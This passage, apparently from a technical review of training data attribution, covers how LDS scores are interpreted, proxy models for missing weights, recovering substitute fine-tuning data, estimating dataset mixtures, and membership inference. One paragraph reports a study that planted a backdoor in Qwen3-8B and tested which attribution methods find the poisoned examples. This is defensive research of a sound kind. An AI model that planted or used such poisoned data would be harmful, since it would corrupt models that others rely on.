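Fine-tuned GPT-2 is probably a much milder case. Suppose chance adds 0.4 times as much variance to its outputs as the choice of data does. Even if all that chance variation changed how much individual examples mattered, $r$ would be about 0.71 and the ceiling about 0.85.

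Ilyas and Engstrom fix the seeds, so their LDS measures how well a method predicts the results of training with those particular seeds. This puts methods that predict the average over seeds at a disadvantage. Under the same assumption, however, a perfect method of that kind would still score about 0.85 on GPT-2, so EK-FAC's score of 0.257 probably has other causes. This version of LDS still measures contribution, because it changes the data and repeats the original training. It doesn't show how the finished model would respond to more training, and nobody can compute it without the training algorithm.

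An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that the LDS can depend very little on the checkpoint. They used TRAK to score Wikipedia passages for their effect on a fine-tuned GPT-2, once with gradients from the fine-tuned model and once with gradients from the original GPT-2. The fine-tuned model's scores got an LDS of 0.161 and the original model's got 0.182. With only 50 retrained subsets, the difference may well be chance, but there is no sign that using the fine-tuned model helped. The original model's gradients may even work better, because a model's gradients on the passages shrink as it learns them.

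LDS also misses some effects of a training recipe. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods should predict how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data. It reports training examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its mean. Suppose adding an example makes half of the runs confidently right and half confidently wrong, with the same average output as before. An LDS test that averages over seeds would show no effect from that example.

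*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* points out that two models of the data can get the same LDS even when they make different predictions for groups of training examples, because LDS only adds up the scores of individual examples.

### Do gradient methods suit the final-model-only setting best?

Wei and colleagues argue that gradient-based methods suit the final-model-only setting better than the other settings. They derive each method by approximating further training, which supports this claim. The results on the concrete and energy data also support it, because the same scores matched the effects of further training but did not match the effects of retraining.

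But those are the only two datasets on which they tested both standards, and both are small regression problems. The match with further training was weak on the photographs and reviews, which are closer to what most people would want to study. Wei and colleagues concede that one could say only the first-order methods resemble further training, only over short periods, and perhaps not at all on the photographs and reviews. Final-model methods did predict retraining better than chance on GPT-2. But none of these studies tested the claim on a language model, where it matters most, by grading the same scores against both standards.

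The comparison also favored further training in some ways. Wei and colleagues chose the damping constant because it improved the match with further training. They also averaged over 100 data orders, which brought the reference closer to what the gradient-based methods estimate. A fair test would use settings chosen separately for each standard.

A theoretical objection also comes from the work of Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who derive influence functions as a limit of differentiating through the whole of training, without assuming a convex loss. If that limit describes a real training run well, there is some reason to expect influence functions to predict retraining too, and their failures might come from crude approximations of the Hessian or from stopping training too early. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* gives a reason to expect failures even without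 these problems, because influence functions cannot account for when an example appeared in training.

Gradient-based methods may not be the best choice for this setting, even if they suit it better than they suit other settings. All eight methods in the comparison use gradients, so the comparison can't show whether a simpler method, such as ranking examples by their loss or by their similarity to the query, would have matched the results of further training just as well. An analyst with enough compute can also train the model further and measure sensitivity directly.

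The results so far are discouraging for someone tracing the cause of a behaviour. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B, then tried to remove it by retraining without the 10% of training examples that each method ranked highest. Leaving out the examples chosen by TracIn, which used checkpoints, reduced the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to 5.3%, almost the same rate as when they removed the poisoned examples directly. Leaving out those chosen by gradient similarity or TRAK kept the rate close to its original level.

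When a model is too large to retrain many times, attribution methods have to be tested another way. *Evaluation*, part of the documentation for Quirke and colleagues' Bergson library, describes a test that uses made-up facts and checks whether a method retrieves training text that logically entails the answer. This tests for corroboration, so a method can do well without finding what influenced the model.

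## When the weights or the training data are missing too

Many outsiders have less access than Wei and colleagues assume in their final-model-only setting. Users of closed models lack the weights, and people who download a typical open-weight model lack the training data. Researchers have tried using another model in place of the missing weights, or other text in place of the missing data.

### Another model in place of the weights

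Zhang and colleagues study analysts who have the complete training data but not the trained model. They describe five situations.

| What the analyst knows about the target model | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Its type of architecture and its answers to queries | GPT-3 | Train a model of the same type on the same data, guessing the details, and have it imitate the target's outputs |
| Its type of architecture only | A model described in a blog post | The same, without the imitation |
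| Its answers to queries only | The music generator Suno | Guess an architecture, train it on the same data and have it imitate the target |
| Almost nothing | A bank's internal risk model | Guess an architecture and train it on the same data |
| Its full configuration, but training is too expensive | A large model that nobody has trained yet | Use an untrained model, or the public model that fine-tuning will start from |

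In the first four situations, the analyst trains a proxy model and calculates attribution scores from the proxy's gradients. Few outsiders have the training data but not the weights, since a developer who withholds the weights usually withholds the data too. The most realistic case is probably a customer who fine-tunes a closed model through an API, and so has the fine-tuning data but never receives the weights.

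Zhang and colleagues' main experiment used ResNet-9, a small image classifier trained on 5,000 photographs of cats and dogs, as the target. They trained several proxies on the same photographs, calculated TRAK scores from each, and compared the scores with the results of retraining ResNet-9 on 50 random subsets.

| Proxy | Parameters relative to the target | LDS | LDS if the proxy imitates the target |
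|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 1 | 0.324 | 0.332 |
| Same layers, but narrower | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| TinyResNet, also missing a layer | 0.015 | 0.212 | 0.208 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 | 0.118 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
| Plain multilayer network | 0.041 | 0.052 | 0.066 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy's type of architecture matters more than its size, and that an analyst who knows the type can safely guess the rest. The table supports the first claim better than the second. An analyst who knew only that the target was a ResNet could easily have chosen ResNet-18, which did worse than the plain convolutional network. The results for a six-layer music generator were similar. A proxy with three layers scored 0.448, nearly as high as one with the correct six (0.458), but a proxy with nine layers scored only 0.287.

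The experiment closest to the API customer's case used GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. A proxy based on DistilGPT2 scored 0.165, against 0.169 for one based on GPT-2 itself. But DistilGPT2 is a compressed version of GPT-2, and customers of closed models seldom have a proxy so similar to the model they use. A proxy with 3% of GPT-2's parameters, pretrained on simple stories, scored 0.104.

Small proxies can work almost as well as large ones if they differ from the target only in size. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, varied the width of ResNets trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Using proxies up to 1,000 times smaller than the largest model lowered the LDS only from 0.21 to 0.19.

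They also trained language models of different sizes on ten different datasets. Across these datasets, the losses of models with 57 million parameters generally rose and fell with those of models with 760 million, although the small models needed only 1/175 of the computation to train. This was true even on tests where the small models answered no better than chance. The losses of models with 40 million parameters tracked those of the large models less reliably on two sets of factual questions. These results come from changing the whole dataset, though, and a single document has a far smaller effect.

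### Imitating the target's outputs

An analyst who can query the target can train the proxy to give the same outputs, a technique called knowledge distillation. For the image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues gave matching the target's outputs 99% of the weight in the training loss and matching the correct labels 1%. The proxies' outputs moved closer to the target's, but no LDS changed by more than 0.03.

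One reason is that two models can give identical outputs but have different gradients. Suppose one model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and another predicts $w_1x_1 + 10\,v_2x_2$, with $v_2 = w_2/10$, so their predictions are the same for every input. Take a test example with inputs $(1, 1)$ and training examples $a$ with $(3, 0)$ and $b$ with $(0, 1)$, and suppose the loss has the same slope with respect to the prediction on all three. In the first model, the dot products of the test gradient with the training gradients are proportional to 3 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. In the second, they are proportional to 3 and 100, so the ranking is reversed.

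Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found a similar gap when they tested whether open language models can be used to explain closed ones. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time to measure its effect. For a typical pair of models, one model's preference for "yes" accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of deletions on one model accounted for only 45% of the variation in their effects on the other. Part of the gap arose because the models agreed on which answer was right, and the gap reversed on questions that both answered correctly. The study is about sentences in a prompt, so it is only an analogy for training data.

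Imitation may also help a proxy capture the quirks of one particular target model, a benefit that the LDS does not measure.

Many analysts couldn't use this technique anyway. The version that Zhang and colleagues tested requires the target model's output probabilities, which some APIs don't provide. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 models for this reason.

### Whether the scores concern the target model

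Zhang and colleagues use the LDS of 0.324 for the proxy with the same architecture as the baseline for an analyst with full access, but they didn't use the original model's weights to calculate it. They computed the proxy scores from newly trained copies of ResNet-9 and compared them with the outputs of other newly trained copies. If the developer had released a model trained with another seed, the proxy scores and the LDS would have been the same.

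Unless a proxy imitates the model someone is using, its scores describe a training recipe, or something close to it, rather than that model. If rankings from different runs of a closed model agree as little as those Lee and colleagues compared, a proxy could describe the average run very well and still be useless for explaining one chatbot's answer.

Attribution scores can be useful even when they come from a model that was not trained on the data being scored. Scores from the original GPT-2 predicted the results of retraining about as well as scores from the fine-tuned model (an LDS of 0.18 against 0.16). Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on the 60% of passages with the highest scores from each model. The two selections worked about equally well, and both gave a lower loss than a random selection. On small image classifiers, TRAK did better than chance even with random parameters,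 both at predicting the results of retraining and at finding flipped labels.

A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so its scores can't explain what a trained model learned. The scores presumably reflect which examples that kind of network treats as similar, and whether their labels agree. That is useful for choosing data before training. A data supplier could also use a proxy to estimate how much their data would typically affect models of a certain kind.

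The API customer's one option that involves the target itself is to measure its sensitivity by training it further. This is possible in principle without seeing the weights if the API allows continued fine-tuning and returns probabilities, but the customer would have to pay for many runs to average out the noise.

### Public text in place of the training data

Morris and colleagues start from the opposite position. They have the weights of a base model, $\theta^{(0)}$, and of a fine-tuned version, $\theta^f$, but not the fine-tuning data, and they look for public text that could replace it. Fine-tuning moved the parameters by $\theta^f - \theta^{(0)}$. A text $x$ that resembles the fine-tuning data should have a negative gradient that points in roughly the same direction, which gives it a high score:

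$$s(x) = -\nabla_\theta L(x;\theta^{(0)})^\top\big(\theta^f-\theta^{(0)}\big).$$

(Morris and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign.) Their method, SELECT, works as follows:

1. Collect a large pool of public text, such as Wikipedia passages.
2. Have the fine-tuned model label each passage, for example as sport or business.
3. Calculate each passage's gradient at several points on the straight line between the two models, using only the last layer to save computation.
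4. Choose passages one at a time so that their gradients together point towards the final model.

Choosing passages one at a time avoids redundancy. When Morris and colleagues took the highest-scoring passages all at once, many were nearly alike, and a model trained on them did worse than one trained on random passages.

SELECT was tested on a GPT-2 Medium model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples of a task. SELECT chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and a new model was trained on those. The table shows the new model's accuracy.

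| Task | Random passages | SELECT | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia, 14 categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB, positive or negative film reviews | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

Much of the success on AG News comes from the labels. Random passages labelled by the fine-tuned model already do well compared with the 25% accuracy expected from guessing, and using the gradients adds another 14 percentage points.

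High accuracy also doesn't mean that the chosen text is similar to the missing data. Morris and colleagues measured the distance between the two using numerical representations of their meaning. On AG News, the distance was 1.11 for random passages and 1.07 for the passages SELECT chose. In a separate check with real training examples instead, it was 0.685. SELECT therefore closed well over half of the gap in accuracy but only about a tenth of the gap in similarity.

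For ordinary text without labels, a much simpler method can do nearly as well as SELECT. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, choosing the passages to which the fine-tuned model assigned the highest probability gave a perplexity of 2.63 (lower is better), compared with 2.61 for SELECT, 4.15 for random passages and 2.15 for the real data. SELECT's advantage over the simpler method was clearer on a model with 3 billion parameters, at 2.30 against 2.76.

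Morris and colleagues also mixed real fine-tuning examples into the pool. Results improved as they added more, and they suggest that SELECT could be used to locate leaked training data. But random selection would also improve with more real examples in the pool, so this is weak evidence that SELECT can pick them out.

SELECT needs the starting weights as well as the final ones, because the final weights alone don't provide a direction for the gradients to match. Near a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of the real training examples sum to nearly zero, but so could those of many other collections of text. When a developer has fine-tuned an open-weight model, the starting weights are often public. For pretraining, the analyst would need the random initial weights, and the difference between those and the final weights would combine the effects of the entire dataset.

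Influence scores for the passages that SELECT chooses would not be training data attribution, because the model may never have trained on them.

### Estimating what kinds of data went in

It may be easier to recover coarse facts about a dataset, such as the share of each topic. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimate these shares from a base model, a fine-tuned model and sample texts from each candidate topic. Like Morris and colleagues, they calculate gradients at points between the two models and check how well the gradients align with the direction of the weight change. They then average the results by topic and convert the averages into shares.

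WARP was tested on BERT and GPT-2 models fine-tuned on known mixtures of classes, such as four kinds of news story. In the best version, a small network was trained on 32 other models with known mixtures to estimate each class's share. Its estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points per class for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, while assuming equal shares gave an error of 15.4. A version that needs no other models had errors of 8.6 and 12.7 points. On BERT, this version did worse than a simple baseline based on which sample texts the fine-tuned model had become better at predicting, which had an error of 6.3 points.

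*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict, from another model's weights and without a base model, how much of that model's training data came from Shakespeare, simple stories and Wikipedia. Reordering a model's neurons changes its list of weights but not its behaviour, so the network is designed to ignore their order. Its average error was 12 percentage points, compared with about 20 for networks that treat the weights as a plain list. The models it read had at most 150,000 parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as GPT-2.

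*The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee et al., 2026) uses the weights of a single layer to predict which classes of picture an image model was fine-tuned on. Accuracy ranged from 79% to 97%, depending on the type of model. The method works better when it first subtracts what the models have in common, for which it can use the base model's weights. If the base model is missing, the method can instead subtract a reference that starts as the average of many models fine-tuned from that base and is then adjusted during training.

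Biggs and Soro (2026), in *A Night at the LLM Zoo*, go in the other direction, from training data to weights. They trained 300 GPT-2 models on different mixtures of web text, books, mathematics, code and French, and found that the mixture accounts for systematic differences among the models. They could then generate working weights for mixtures that none of the models had been trained on.

Most of these methods learn from models whose training data is known. Training such models is feasible when they are small or the fine-tuning runs are short, but an outsider can't train hundreds of models similar to a frontier model. The methods also cover only categories that the analyst chose in advance. Even a perfect estimate of each category's share of the training data would not show which data caused a behaviour. For example, knowing that a tenth of a model's training data is code does not establish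 whether the model learned to reason step by step from that code.

### Detecting a document and explaining an output

Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular document was in the training data. Zhang and colleagues mention it as the usual approach when the data is missing, but leave it out of their study because it is a different task. The idea is that a model should give a higher probability to text it has trained on. But a model also gives a high probability to text that is easy to predict, so a good test has to separate the two.

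Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a randomized experiment on OLMo 2 1B. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair. They then repeated a 50-billion-token training stage, replacing a small part of the original data with the chosen documents. The Allen Institute for AI had already released a model trained with the same seed on the original data, so they could compare the two models.

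For documents new to the model, one exposure raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average. This effect is detectable across many documents but not in a single one. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unused documents, the test found only 3.8% of the used ones. If 0.2% of the documents under suspicion had been in the training data, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms.

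Repeated documents were easier to find. The test caught 79% of the scientific papers from the website arXiv that appeared eight times in training, although this figure rests on only about 100 pairs. Testing a whole collection also helped, and thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on it. But an outsider is unlikely to have such a close comparison model, and would need 87 pairs with only the public checkpoint from before that training stage.

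The study also found that a model can become better at predicting a document it has never seen. Most of the inserted text came from arXiv papers, and after training on it, the model gave higher probabilities even to arXiv papers that Banaei and colleagues had held back. This gain was almost twice as large as the extra gain from training on a paper itself. An author who compared the two models without also testing held-back papers could easily conclude that the developer had used their work when it had used only similar work.

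*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) makes a more general objection. To use such a test as proof, one has to know how often it gives a positive result when the developer did not use the document. Measuring that requires otherwise identical models trained without the document, which the accuser can't produce. Text published after training is a poor substitute because it may differ from the document in other ways. Banaei and colleagues avoided the problem by deciding at random which documents to insert, which an outsider can't do once a model is finished.

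Even certain proof that a document was in the training data would not show whether it influenced a particular output. Suppose a chatbot repeats a false claim from a newspaper article, and the newspaper proves that the article was in the training data. Fifty other articles may have contained the same claim, and then the chatbot would probably have repeated it anyway. Banaei and colleagues measured how training on a document changed the probability of that same document, but the newspaper would need to know how training on its article changed the probability of the chatbot's answer.

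Matching the answer to the article doesn't settle this either. *DataDignity* (2026) is subtitled *Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models*, but its aim is to find the document that most likely supports an answer. The benchmark includes decoy documents that cover the same topic but omit the crucial fact, so a method can't succeed by matching topics alone. In the newspaper's case, however, all fifty-one articles support the claim.
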